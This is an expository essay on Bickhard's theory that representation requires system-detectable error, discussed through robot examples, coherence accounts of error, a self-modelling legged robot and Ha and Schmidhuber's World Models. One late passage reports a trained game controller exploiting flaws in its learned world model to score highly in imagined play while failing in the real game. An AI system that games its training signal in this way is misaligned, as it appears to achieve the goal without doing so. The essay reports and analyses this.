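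The link between A and S27 works as a claim that A-type environments are also S27-type environments. For the robot, this means that whatever gives a little under a gentle push will open under a hard one. The claim is not written anywhere in the robot and consists entirely in A's control over the choice of strategy. It can still be false, because it goes beyond the fact that the thing ahead gave by a centimetre.

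If a chain is holding the door, the robot pushes and the load does not drop. The strategy has failed, and the failure is a state of the robot's own machinery, so it can affect what the robot does next. No outside observer has to compare the robot's states with the door.

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard (1993) distinguishes two ways such a machine can go wrong. A strategy may never reach any of its final states, perhaps because it loops forever, which falsifies the claim on which it was selected. Or the strategy may finish as expected without satisfying the goal, which he calls an instrumental error. For example, if the handle comes off in the robot's grip, the load drops as expected but the corridor stays dark.

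| What happens | Motor load drops | Light reading rises | What the robot registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens | Yes | Yes | Success |
| A chain holds the door | No | No | The strategy failed |
| The handle comes off | Yes | No | The strategy worked but the goal is still active |
| The handle comes off and someone switches on a corridor lamp | Yes | Yes | Success |

In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard says that a frog represents the possibility of flicking its tongue and eating, not flies. Its visual system enters a state that correlates with flies, and this state indicates that possibility. *Beyond the mirror* (2024), a later restatement of the theory, distinguishes what an anticipation contains from what it presupposes. Someone reaching for a coffee cup anticipates picking it up, which presupposes that the cup is not broken, even if the person has not thought about breakage.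 If the cup is broken, the action goes wrong, so the presupposition affects the outcome even though the anticipation does not explicitly represent it.

### Why encodings cannot be the foundation

Bickhard gives the name encodingism to the assumption that representations are, at bottom, encodings. His model of an encoding is Morse code, where three dots stand in for the letter S. He has no objection to codes, which are useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. His argument is that they cannot be the most basic kind of representation:

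1. An encoding borrows its content from another representation. Three dots mean S because people who already understood "S" made them stand for it.
2. The other representation may be an encoding too, but the borrowing has to stop somewhere, or there would be no content to borrow.
3. A representation at the lowest level cannot borrow its content, or it would not be at the lowest level.
4. If it is nevertheless an encoding, its content can only come from itself. The result is "X represents whatever X represents", which gives X no content.
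5. The lowest level therefore cannot consist of encodings.

A correspondence theorist will object to the fourth step, because a natural correlation might supply the content without any borrowing. *Beyond the mirror* responds with the example of tree rings. The number of rings corresponds to the tree's age, but it represents the age only to someone who knows about rings and annual growth. That knowledge is itself a representation, so the content is still borrowed.

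Correspondences are also far too common. Bickhard points out that a brain state that corresponds to a table in front of someone also corresponds to the light from the table, chemical activity in the retina, the table's manufacture and the supernova that made its raw materials. Something has to select one of these as the state's content.

Bickhard extends the argument to trained neural networks. Training sets up correspondences between patterns of activation and categories in the environment, but only the user, designer or observer knows what the patterns correspond to. The X-ray networks fit this description. Zech and colleagues could connect the scores with hospitals because they had records of where each image came from, while the networks had only the images. Bickhard was writing decades before today's language models, about networks that sorted inputs into classes. He saw a use for them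 as differentiators, which could become part of a representing system if their outputs guided a choice of actions. *The Whole Person* (2025), which sets out his whole system, still treats the idea that representation is encoding correspondence as one of the central mistakes of Western thought.

Two further arguments depend on the first, and one concerns the origin of representation. Nothing in the early universe represented anything, so representation must have arisen from things that were not representations. Encodings cannot arise this way if they always need earlier encodings. Fodor had concluded from a similar difficulty that people are born with their basic concepts. Bickhard replies that evolution would have had the same problem in producing those concepts.

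The other argument is that a system whose representations are all encodings cannot check whether they are accurate. It would need access to the thing encoded, but it can only compare encodings with one another. A classifier that compared its score with its hidden activations would be comparing two products of the same image. Two independent sensors can disagree, which at least shows that one of them is wrong, but Bickhard thinks that checking against other representations only "spreads the circularity out a little". His own machine also relies on readings, such as motor load, but they need not be accurate about anything, because the machine only has to detect whether it has entered the expected state.

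#### Does a system have to know its own content?

A better reply for the correspondence theorist is that a state can have content even if the system does not know what that content is. A tree's rings represent nothing to the tree because it makes no use of them, but a state that drives a system's behaviour may represent something to that system. Fodor, Dretske and Millikan each tried to explain what fixes the content of such a state without appealing to anyone's knowledge of it. Bickhard is right that a person must know a code to read it, but this does not imply that a state has no content until somebody can read it.

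According to *Beyond the mirror*, an agent has to know about a correlation before it can use it as a representation, so the knowledge cannot consist of the correlation. This assumes the point in dispute, since correspondence theorists claim that systems use correlations without knowing about them. Bickhard's own design allows something similar, because the robot's anticipation is true only if no chain holds the door, yet the robot does not represent chains.

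Bickhard's design allows a false presupposition to affect the system, which he complains that rival theories do not. On Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, an observer who can see both the foxes and the cats can work out that Joan's state is wrong about a fox, but the theory gives Joan no way to do so. Bickhard also describes a biological case in which a poison mimics a transmitter molecule. The poison can trigger activity in a cell only because the transmitter can, while the transmitter's effect does not depend on the poison's. The poison therefore has the same relation to the transmitter as the fox has to the cat, yet nobody needs to say that the cell has misrepresented anything. The demand for detectable error is a stronger reason to take Bickhard's theory seriously than the argument about borrowed content.

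### Learning, and whose error the training loss is

Bickhard also defends the demand by appeal to learning:

1. Error can guide what a system does only if the system can detect it.
2. Learning a new representation requires guidance by representational error, unless someone designed the result beforehand.
3. So a system that learns new representations must be able to detect errors in the ones it has.

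The machine with G202 does not yet learn. When a strategy fails, the machine either leaves the loop or returns to its strategies, and Bickhard admits that very little follows from the failure. He proposes adding a second system that switches on after a failure. This system tries changes to the first system's organisation, such as linking state A to pulling instead of pushing, and switches off once the strategies succeed. Detection and correction are separate parts of the design, so a machine could detect its errors without being able to correct them.

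Gradient descent is an obvious test of the argument because it improves a network's internal states using an error signal that the network never receives. In the cat picture example, the training program calculated a loss of 0.36 and used it to raise two weights. The network only multiplied numbers, and none of its activations held the loss. Its output for that picture would have been 0.4 whatever the label was.

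Bickhard could answer that people designed the result beforehand, since annotators had already decided which pictures counted as cats. That is a fair description of the outputs, but not of the hidden states. Zech and colleagues' networks learned to recognise hospitals, although nobody designed them to.

He could instead count the training program as part of the system. The enlarged system does register a mismatch between an output and a label, but on his view both have content only for the people who chose them. This is the circular kind of check again. It can also miss the representational error. If the hidden neuron in the invented hospital example meant *pneumonia*, it was wrong about 700 patients, yet training strengthened its influence because that lowered the loss.

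The training signal determines whose error the loss measures. With labels, the loss measures disagreement with the annotators. In next-word prediction, the enlarged system forms an expectation about its next input and then receives that input. This is closer to Bickhard's machine, but the text continues the same way whatever the model predicts, so the error is not the failure of an action. Reward comes closest when it depends on an action's result. If a model writes a program that crashes, the enlarged system has tried something that did not work. Even then, a low reward does not show that an anticipation was false, because the model might have anticipated the crash.

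If a representation is any internal state that carries information and affects behaviour, the second step of the argument is false, because networks trained by gradient descent acquire many such states without detecting errors in them. Bickhard can defend the step by denying that these states are representations. But his reason would be that the network cannot detect their errors, and this is the criterion that the argument was supposed to support. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a system must have some way to detect that its representations are wrong if it has to keep correcting them after its trainers have left.

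### A goal that is only a switch

The robot's goal itself seems to have to represent something. If the goal is an open door, the robot must apparently represent an open door, so the design would explain one representation by assuming another.

Bickhard replies that a goal can be a switch. In a thermostat, temperature bends a strip made of two metals, and the strip turns the furnace on or off without representing anything. G202 need only be a switch that takes the machine out of the loop when a condition is met and sends it back to a strategy when it isn't. Bickhard also explains anticipated outcomes without assuming representation. A machine that anticipated an open door would have to represent the door, so his machine anticipates one of its own internal states. It does this with a pointer, a stored address like those a computer program uses to find its routines. The pointer links a strategy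 to the state it should produce, without describing either.

This removes the content from the goal but doesn't explain what counts as failure for the system itself. If a switch stays on, that makes no difference to the switch. Dretske and Millikan would explain the failure by the system's history, but a system has no access to its history, so Bickhard needs an account of function that does not depend on the past.

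Bickhard starts from a flame, which lasts only as long as it exchanges material and heat with its surroundings. The flame's heat serves a function for it by keeping the temperature high enough for burning to continue. This is true whatever the flame's past. Likewise, the heart of a lion that had just popped into existence would serve a function. A stopped heart is harder for this account to accommodate, because it contributes nothing. Bickhard says it can still *have* a function as a member of a class of similar hearts, but he leaves most of the details to other work.

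Bickhard finds a primitive form of representation in systems that can switch between several ways of keeping themselves going as conditions change. He thinks single-celled organisms may be complex enough to qualify. A bacterium that keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and changes direction when the concentration falls, seems to fit his description.

If the door robot never opens another door, it will stand in the corridor intact, whereas a flame without oxygen goes out. The robot's success matters to the people who put it there, so on Bickhard's account of function its failures may be failures only for them. A robot that had to find its own charger would depend more on its successes, but it would still stay intact with a flat battery. To have representations of its own, a machine may therefore need more than the states, goal and strategies of the original sketch.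 Its continued existence may also have to depend on whether its anticipations are right.

### Finding the assumption that failed

The robot's push may fail because a chain is holding the door, the motor is weak, the floor is slippery or the load sensor is broken. Bickhard claims only that failure shows at least one presupposition is false, and his 1993 paper allows that any conclusion about the reason is open to revision. Philosophers of science associate the same problem with the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that a failed experiment counts against the assumptions behind a prediction as a group, without showing which one is false.

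Bickhard's learning system can work without a diagnosis, because it varies the machine's organisation until something succeeds, but this may take a long time. Suppose ten either-or settings determine what the robot does at a door. The failure rules out only the combination in use, out of 1,024. If exactly one of the others works, a robot that tries them in random order will need 512 attempts on average.

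Gradient descent divides up responsibility for an error much more efficiently. In the cat example, it found a slope for each weight and changed both weights in proportion to their slopes after a single picture. To do this, it needs a formula that connects every weight to the loss, and the robot has no formula that connects its settings to a chain on the far side of a door. The slopes also show only how to change the weights, not which assumption about the world is false. They would be the same whether the network had misread the picture or the annotator had mislabelled it.

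To find the false assumption, a system needs its assumptions in a form it can examine. *Beyond the mirror* proposes that this requires a second system, which interacts with the first as the first interacts with the world. A two-year-old acts as if a hidden toy still exists but, on this theory, does not represent the toy's permanence. Children become able to represent such things at around three and a half to four years old.

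The evidence comes from a test in which a researcher holds a toy block at 45 degrees and asks a child whether it will fall when released, then does the same with a second block. Finally, the researcher leans the two blocks against each other and asks again. Three-year-olds get the last question wrong, while nearly all four- and five-year-olds get it right. A follow-up study added a second reflection task and tested whether better self-control, working memory or mental flexibility could explain the difference. Its results favoured reflection as the explanation. However, children only make predictions in the blocks test, so it does not show whether reflection helps a child find the mistaken assumption behind an action that has just failed.

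### Beliefs nobody tests and errors nobody can detect

Bickhard argues that an indication can exist without leading to action, so people can represent things they never act on. The sight of a glass can indicate both drinking and throwing, and someone who does neither still represents both possibilities. Indications can also form long chains. Until they learn otherwise, a traveller assumes they can still reach their living room by plane, taxi and commuter train.

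Bickhard explains the representation of physical objects in the same way. For a child, a toy block is a set of possible actions, such as looking, chewing, dropping and throwing, each of which indicates that the others are available. These possibilities remain if the child moves the block or puts it in the toy box, but not if someone burns it. Representing numbers requires another level, a second system that interacts with the first. If the first system repeats an action three times, the number three is a property of what it did, and the second system could represent that property.

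This works better for living rooms than for the belief that a certain star exploded before the Earth formed. Some chain of possible actions connects that belief to a telescope, but the same chain leads to beliefs about thousands of other stars. A belief about an explosion also does not seem to be about telescopes. Bickhard says that his treatment of objects and numbers needs much development and is meant only to show that they do not rule out his theory.

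The lamp in the last row of the table raises a different difficulty. The robot registers success although the door is shut. It anticipated a lower load and a bright reading and got both, so Bickhard would have to say that only an observer can call this an error. But then the robot's content is no longer about doors opening. It covers any surroundings that produce the two readings, including a loose handle with a lamp nearby, which makes it about as broad as the "fly or pellet" content that the crude causal theory attributed to the frog. Bickhard maintains that the disjunction problem does not arise for him, and he counts this breadth as a strength, because a system needs to distinguish between environments only where the difference affects what it can do.

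Many errors seem real even though the person who makes them never finds out, such as believing a false rumour until death. Bickhard asks only that error be *potentially* detectable, so he can say that some action would have exposed the rumour. Likewise, the robot would have discovered the shut door by driving forward. But its mistake counts as detectable only if the bright reading is linked to driving forward, and the theory provides no content until someone specifies all such links.

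Much of this disagreement is about the words "for the system". Bickhard argues that a state can represent something for a system only if it can be right for that system, and that it can be right for the system only if it can also be wrong for it. A critic can accept this and still deny that every representation in a system has to be a representation *for* that system. System-detectable error would then identify the representations that a system has some chance of correcting unaided, which is a good reason to look for it in a machine, but a machine without it might still represent things.

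### Enactivism and the predictive brain

Bickhard's emphasis on action and on systems that keep themselves going brings him close to enactivism, the view that cognition consists in an organism's interaction with its environment rather than in building an inner picture. But he mostly traces his ideas to other sources, naming the American pragmatists, Heidegger and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how infants build up knowledge of objects by handling them.

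He also differs from enactivists over content. Some, including Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, hold that basic cognition has no content, whereas Bickhard wants to explain how even very simple systems can have content that is true or false. He criticises Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists whose theory of self-producing organisms inspired much of enactivism, as idealists about language. In his view, they respond to the problem of checking representations against the world by giving up the idea of a world independent of us. On his account, failed actions make this unnecessary, because events in the environment can show an anticipation to be false even if the system has no description of that environment.

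Theories of the predictive brain, which might seem closer to Bickhard's view, hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself to reduce its prediction errors. The free-energy principle, the most ambitious of them, applies a similar idea to all living things. It holds that they perceive and act in ways that keep down a mathematical measure related to surprise. In *Encultured minds, not error reduction minds*, Mirski, Bickhard and colleagues (2020) object that the principle cannot account for norms that emerge within a culture. *Beyond the mirror* gives the example of norms at a family dinner, which children learn by interacting with other people.

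Many predictive theories describe the brain as a Bayesian system that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. Choe (2022), in *Critique of Bayesianism by Mark Bickhard*, quotes Bickhard's main objection that such a procedure redistributes probability among hypotheses it already has and never produces a new one.

The door robot can illustrate this. Suppose it has two hypotheses, "push" and "pull", each with a probability of 0.5. The right action fails one time in ten and the wrong action always fails. The robot pushes, and the door stays shut. The probability of "push" becomes

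(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

so the robot pulls, and this fails too. The two failures together are equally likely on either hypothesis, so both probabilities return to 0.5. In fact the door slides sideways, and the robot could go on pushing and pulling all night without ever considering it.

Some Bayesian models can add hypotheses as they go, but only from a family the modeller has defined. Bickhard's learning system has a similar limitation. It can try new arrangements of strategies and links, but it will not open the door either if neither its parts nor its ways of varying them allow a sideways movement.

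## A robot that learns a model of its own body

Bickhard's door robot could register that a push had failed, but it could not find out why. A real four-legged robot got further, because its software tested rival explanations of its sensor readings against one another. *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes how the robot worked out the shape of its body from the way it tilted when it moved, then used the result to plan a walk. After it lost part of a leg, it estimated the length of what remained and planned a different walk.

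### Choosing movements by disagreement

The robot has eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint that measures its angle, and two sensors that measure the tilt of its main body. The sensors don't measure how long the limbs are or how they connect, so the software has to infer both. It does this with self-models, which are simulated bodies made of eight limbs. Each one predicts how far the real body will tilt after a given movement.

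The software works in a cycle:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records the tilt.
2. A search program looks for 15 candidate models that fit all the readings so far. It varies the models at random and favours those that predict the readings better.
3. The program simulates possible movements on every candidate and picks the movement on which their predictions differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the new reading.

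After 16 rounds, the program uses the most accurate model to simulate ways of walking. The robot then performs the best one.

The robot learns its self-model from prediction error, here the difference between the predicted and the measured tilt. Unlike the labels for the X-ray networks, this signal comes from the robot's own movements. The process also causes little wear, since it needs about 250,000 simulations but only 16 physical movements. Bongard and colleagues note that robots that recover from damage by physical trial and error need hundreds or thousands of tests.

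### A worked cycle

Suppose a simpler robot has two legs, 20 cm apart, each with a 10 cm thigh and a 10 cm shin. With both legs straight and at right angles to the body, the robot should stand level, but it leans 14° to the right.

Two candidate models fit this reading. In the shin model, the right shin has lost 5 cm. In the thigh model, the right thigh has lost 5 cm. Either way the right leg reaches 15 cm below the body and the left leg reaches 20 cm, so

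tan(lean) = (20 − 15) / 20 = 0.25

which gives a lean of 14°.

The robot can also fold a knee so that the shin points straight forward and adds nothing to the leg's reach. The program works out what each model predicts:

| Movement | Shin model | Thigh model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both legs straight | 14° right | 14° right | 0° |
| Fold the left knee | 14° left | 14° left | 0° |
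| Fold the right knee | 27° right | 37° right | 10° |

The robot folds its right knee because only that movement can distinguish the two models. The sensor reads 28°. The shin model's prediction is off by 1° and the thigh model's by 9°, so the program keeps the shin model and uses it for planning.

The first reading showed only that something in the old model was false, which is all Bickhard's design can detect. The second reading narrowed the fault to one segment of one leg, which was possible because the program had written out both possibilities in a form that made different predictions.

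But both models assume a level floor. Suppose the legs are intact and the floor slopes down to the robot's right by 14°. The robot leans 14° at first, as before. When it folds its right knee, it leans 27° + 14° = 41°, which is much closer to the thigh model's prediction than to the shin model's. When it folds its left knee, it leans about 13° to the left, close to the thigh model's prediction of 14°. The program would wrongly conclude that the thigh had lost 5 cm.

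Turning around would expose the mistake, because the robot would then lean to its left, but both models predict that it would still lean to its right. Since the models agree, the program gives that movement no priority. Choosing movements by disagreement efficiently tests whatever the models disagree about, but it does not test assumptions they share.

### The damage experiment

Bongard and colleagues compared their method with two others that used the same number of physical movements and a similar amount of computing. One made all 16 movements at random and then searched for models. The other alternated between moving and modelling, as their method did, but chose each movement at random. The researchers ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it.

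| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements, alternating with modelling | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

With 30 runs each, the difference between 13 and 8 successes could easily be chance. The result after the damage is firmer. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, so the full method's average error was about 22% of the true length, against 47% and 58% for the other two methods. Its errors also varied much less from run to run.

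Estimating the damage was easier than discovering the body from scratch. Every run after the damage started from the best model found beforehand, and the program could change only the sizes of the limbs, not how they connected. Even the best method ended with the wrong body plan in 17 of 30 runs when it started from scratch.

The self-model was good enough for planning walks. Before the robot was damaged, the researchers used the model to plan 30 walks and had the robot perform them all. The robot tended to move forward, though not exactly as far as the simulation predicted. It showed no such tendency when it performed 30 random sets of movements. The researchers give an example of the damaged robot's new gait but do not repeat this comparison for it.

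The experiment also provides more evidence about diagnosing damage than about noticing it. Modelling restarts when the robot registers an unexpected pattern of readings or receives an external signal. Bongard and colleagues measured how well the program identified the damage after modelling restarted, but they didn't report how often the robot would notice damage unaided or raise a false alarm.

The robot also cannot look up whether its final model is right, and the best available indication is how much the candidate models disagree. Across the 30 undamaged runs of the full method, runs with more disagreement tended to have more error, with a rank correlation of 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers therefore selected the run whose candidates agreed most, and it had converged towards the correct body.

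### Self-models after 2006

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) lists several later robots, from 2019 to 2024, that learned models of their own structure or movement and can keep recalibrating them against sensor data. Other walking robots have no separate model. Instead, a trained network controls the legs and uses the sensor data to infer facts about the body and the terrain implicitly. Such a network might compensate for a short leg, but researchers would need probes and interventions to find out whether any of its states represented the leg's length. Bongard and colleagues chose explicit simulations partly to avoid this difficulty, because they could judge a simulated body by looking at it.

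Geiping's experiments apply the idea to language models, whose ordinary training gives them no observations of their internal states. He trained them to answer questions such as which of a layer's specialised sub-networks, called experts, ranked highest for a given word. One of the models has 256 experts in each layer, so a guess would rarely be right, and anyone with access to the computation can check the answer. The models learned to answer such questions, but their training signal came from people who could already read those states, whereas nobody gave the four-legged robot a comparable signal about the shape of its body.

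### Checking one representation against another

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski defend a coherence account of error detection, in which a system detects a wrong representation by finding that it conflicts with other information. *I Err, Therefore I Think* (Bielecka, 2019) presents this as Bickhard's system-detectable error with the added condition that a system has access to whether its representation is adequate as long as it can detect inconsistency in its information. Bielecka combines this with a functional account of content, so the comparison has to reveal that something is wrong but doesn't have to determine what the state represents.

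Gładziejewski (2020), in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Is coherence a guide to truth?"), explains the account with a frog whose visual system represents a fly while the touch receptors on its tongue represent a bumblebee. The two representations conflict, so the frog's brain rejects the visual one, which it treats as less reliable. The brain only needs to respond appropriately to the conflict, without forming a further representation that the fly representation is false.

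Bickhard would object that the frog is only comparing representations with one another, which he considers circular. Bielecka and Miłkowski's 2020 chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, offers a way to avoid the circularity by treating the coherence check as pure computation with no semantic function. A circuit can subtract one number from another and react to the difference without interpreting either number.

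Some such circuits do not detect representational errors. Bielecka and Miłkowski discuss the Watt governor, a mechanical device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. It responds when the engine runs too fast or too slowly, but it does not detect errors in its own measurement of the speed. A better controller would compare two independent speed indicators. If one reads 100 revolutions a minute and the other reads 80, at least one is wrong, and the controller can respond to the discrepancy. Many trained neural networks detect no discrepancies during use.

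The four-legged robot does better than the governor because when a self-model predicts the wrong tilt, the program replaces it, and this changes how the robot walks. But the 15 candidate models are not independent indicators, because the program fits them all to the same tilt readings. The joint sensors only confirm that the joints reached the angles the program commanded. If a tilt sensor always read 5° too high, nothing else on the robot would reveal the error, and the program would favour models of a crooked body. Vibrating a tendon can make the stretch sensors in a human muscle give false readings, as Geiping notes, but people are better placed than the robot because they also calibrate their sense of where their limbs are by looking at them.

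Bielecka and Miłkowski also use error to argue that representations are real. Their example is Alice, who waits at a bus stop because she doesn't know that the service ended the day before. She would seem irrational if we couldn't explain her behaviour by her false belief. The robot is in a similar position just after it loses part of a leg. Its planner may work perfectly and still produce a bad walk, because it still plans for the undamaged body.

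Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent. He also points out that realist theories, which treat representations as real internal states, do not require coherence. So a robot without these mechanisms could still have representations, but it would be a poorer example of an agent.

### When consistent representations are false together

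On the sloping floor, the thigh model was false even though it agreed fairly well with every reading. This is an instance of a familiar objection in theories of knowledge. Many sets of representations can each be internally consistent but contradict one another, so consistency alone doesn't show which one is true.

Gładziejewski adopts the philosopher Paul Thagard's definition of coherence, which makes the problem precise. A system accepts or rejects each representation in a set. Some pairs of representations fit together, such as an observation and a hypothesis that explains it, and these add to a total score if the system accepts both or rejects both. Other pairs conflict, and these add to the score if the system accepts one and rejects the other. The most coherent combination of choices is the one with the highest score.

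The robot can accept or reject each of three representations: the 14° reading, "the right leg is short" and "the floor slopes". If it accepts the reading, it earns 1 point for each explanation it also accepts, because both fit the reading. The explanations compete, so accepting one and rejecting the other earns 2 points. Accepting the reading and just one explanation therefore scores 3, whichever explanation it is, while accepting all three representations scores only 2. Coherence rules out accepting both explanations but doesn't determine which one to accept.

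Reversing every decision also leaves the total unchanged, so the system could still score 3 while rejecting its own sensor reading. The reading therefore needs support from something other than coherence. Thagard gives priority to data, and Gładziejewski notes that many philosophers make a similar compromise by allowing some representations support that does not come only from fitting in with others. In the example, turning around would supply the missing evidence if the system gave priority to its sensor readings and included slopes among its possible explanations.

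Gładziejewski is more interested in cases where seeking coherence *causes* error in healthy minds. A witness to a car crash may never have stored which road sign stood at the junction. When a police officer asks, the witness's memory fills the gap with a sign that is common at junctions, perhaps a give-way sign, although the real one was a stop sign. People also defend beliefs by adding more beliefs. When a religious leader's prophecy of the end of the world fails, the leader may decide that prayer postponed it, which restores consistency by adding a second false belief.

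He argues that these cases do not refute the principle that coherence is a guide to truth. Some come from a mechanism that is good enough for its usual work but fails outside it, just as a program that uses Newton's physics gives wrong answers for objects near the speed of light. In others, accuracy may not be the mechanism's purpose. An alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast to get its owner out of bed works as intended when it shows the wrong time. This defence makes the principle harder to test, because a critic who finds a coherent falsehood must also show that the mechanism was meant to be accurate and was working on the kind of problem it was built for.

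Bielecka can answer the original objection more simply, because she takes truth to be correspondence with the world and uses coherence only to detect error. A consistent set of representations can therefore be false without the system noticing. Bielecka and Miłkowski also appeal to *independent* indicators, which make such unnoticed errors less likely. If two indicators are each wrong one time in ten and their faults are unrelated, both are wrong only one time in a hundred. If both depend on one sensor that is wrong one time in ten, they are wrong together one time in ten.

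How well agreement tracks accuracy has to be measured in each system. For the four-legged robot, the correlation of 0.425 suggests that agreement among its models was a useful but far from certain guide to their accuracy.

### What the designers supplied

Bongard and colleagues limited the body models the robot could consider, although they did not tell it how its limbs connected or give it a contingency plan for a broken leg. Every candidate model had eight limbs in a flat arrangement, and after the damage only the limbs' sizes could vary. If a joint had jammed instead, the program could only have searched for limb sizes that imitated the effects of the jam.

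The designers also supplied the physics of the simulation. The robot measures tilt but not distance, so its readings cannot directly show whether a walk would move it forward. The simulation calculates how far a body model with the correct tilt would travel, which lets the robot use tilt readings to predict distance. The designers also decided that a wrong tilt prediction counts as an error, that the model is corrected when it disagrees with the sensor, and that the goal is to move forward.

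For a functional account of content, this raises the question of whose standards the robot fails to meet when its self-model is wrong. In *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego*, a commentary on Bielecka's book, Piekarski (2020) argues that functional accounts have trouble with two problems about norms, which he calls the problems of attribution and of the observer, but he thinks Bielecka's theory can be supplemented to deal with them. The robot's designers were the observers who set the standard, and the robot can detect that it has fallen short of that standard but cannot question it.

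### Can an agent revise its own categories?

A more independent robot could add "slope" or "jammed joint" to its own list of possibilities. Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, asks how far this could go. His argument is philosophical and starts from robots that build a map while working out where they are on it. The map and the robot's estimate of its position depend on each other, so the robot may be wrong about both. Windridge claims that it still cannot doubt which motor command it has given. If the effects of its commands changed randomly, it could never settle on a map.

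If the effects of the robot's actions changed in a regular way, the robot could not detect the change even in principle. For example, if someone swapped the left and right turns of a robot whose only sensor was a front bumper, it would build a map that was a mirror image of the room. Every prediction from that map would come true, so the robot could not tell whether its motors or its map was reversed.

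Windridge's claim is about commands rather than movements. The four-legged robot's joint sensors could show that a leg had failed to reach the commanded angle, but not that the command itself differed from the intended one.

Evidence that an agent gathered before changing its categories may also be useless for judging the new ones. Suppose the agent merges its categories for colour and shape, so that each shape can have only one colour. It can no longer distinguish some objects that it used to tell apart, and it cannot tell whether the objects it now perceives are the same ones as before.

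His solution is to build new categories on top of old ones without replacing them. A robot that already represents solid objects and can detect contact might discover that some objects have room for others inside, and so form the category *container*. It can test whether an object is a container by trying to put something in it, and whether the category is worth having by checking if it shortens the robot's description of its possible actions. The category would not be worth having if the world held only one container.

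A robot that discovers that certain patches of pixels move together can describe what it sees far more briefly as objects. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, while three objects that can each be in any of 10,000 places have only 10,000³, or a trillion, arrangements.

According to Windridge, the lowest level has to stay fixed for this to work. A program that explores the web, for example, could invent new ways to classify pages but could never alter its basic ability to move from one page to another. His argument shows that an agent can't revise everything at once, because a test needs something to hold constant, but it's less clear that the same level must always stay fixed. An agent might assume its motors are accurate while it recalibrates its camera, then assume the camera is accurate while it checks the motors. This would not detect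 a swap that left every prediction unchanged.

His test for new categories also measures usefulness, which is not the same as accuracy. The X-ray networks' sensitivity to hospitals was useful too, as long as the images came from the hospitals in their training data. A robot that had only walked on one sloping floor might likewise adopt "short-thighed" as a compact description of itself, and nothing would lead it to drop the category until it walked somewhere else.

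## Agents that learn to predict their surroundings

The four-legged robot learned the shape of its body, but its designers wrote the physics used to predict its tilt from that shape. An agent with a world model has to learn the physics as well. A world model is a network trained to predict how an environment responds to the agent's actions, so the agent can practise on the predictions instead of in the environment. The agent's predictions can prove false, as Bickhard requires, but only while it is receiving real observations.

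### A game learned from recordings

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent that plays video games and has three parts:

1. The vision network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts it so that a decoder can rebuild the frame from the list.
2. The memory network predicts the next list from the current one, the agent's action and its own hidden state, which summarises what has happened so far. It gives probabilities for several possible futures.
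3. The controller chooses an action from the current list and the hidden state.

In a car-racing game, the controller had 867 adjustable numbers, while the other two parts together had about 4.8 million. Only the controller learned from the game's score. The other two parts learned from the video in 10,000 recordings of random driving.

A controller that received only the compressed frame averaged 632 points over 100 tracks and wobbled on bends. Adding the hidden state raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. A larger controller without the hidden state reached only 788, so the extra size doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement.

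In the second game, a version of Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The game counts as solved at an average score of 750. This time the memory network also predicted whether the player was about to die, so it could completely replace the game during training. An evolutionary search tried out many controllers inside this substitute and favoured those that survived longest. The researchers then ran the best controller in the real game.

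### How the controller exploited the model

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. These movements did not work in the real game. The memory network had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reached, and a search for high scores will find the places where the model's errors raise the score. The controller could also read the hidden state that generated the imagined game, which gave it information a player would not normally see. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode as a case of an agent exploiting the quirks of a neural network.

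Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imagined game more random. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program samples from the possible futures that the memory network predicts. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where a player moving at random survived 210 steps on average.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the imagined game | Steps survived in the real game |
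|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the imagined environment did no better than random movement in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, they didn't need a trick to score well, because the imagined monsters never fired. Suppose the memory network gives a 5% chance that a monster will fire at the next step. At a temperature of 1, the program samples a fireball 5% of the time. At 0.1, it raises the probabilities of firing and not firing to the tenth power and rescales them, so the chance of a fireball falls to about one in six trillion. The network may therefore have represented the danger quite well, with the information lost only during sampling.

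The best temperature made the imagined game harder than the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber could find that temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game, because the imagined scores don't show which of them are false. They also describe a way to correct the model itself by having the trained agent play the real game, retraining the memory network on recordings of that play, and repeating the process. Their two games were simple enough to need only one round.

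### Imagination in Dreamer 4

Ha and Schmidhuber traced their idea to papers that Schmidhuber had published since 1990. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces its later development to MuZero, which combines a learned model with a search through possible moves, and to Dreamer, which learns its behaviour entirely from experience simulated by its learned model.

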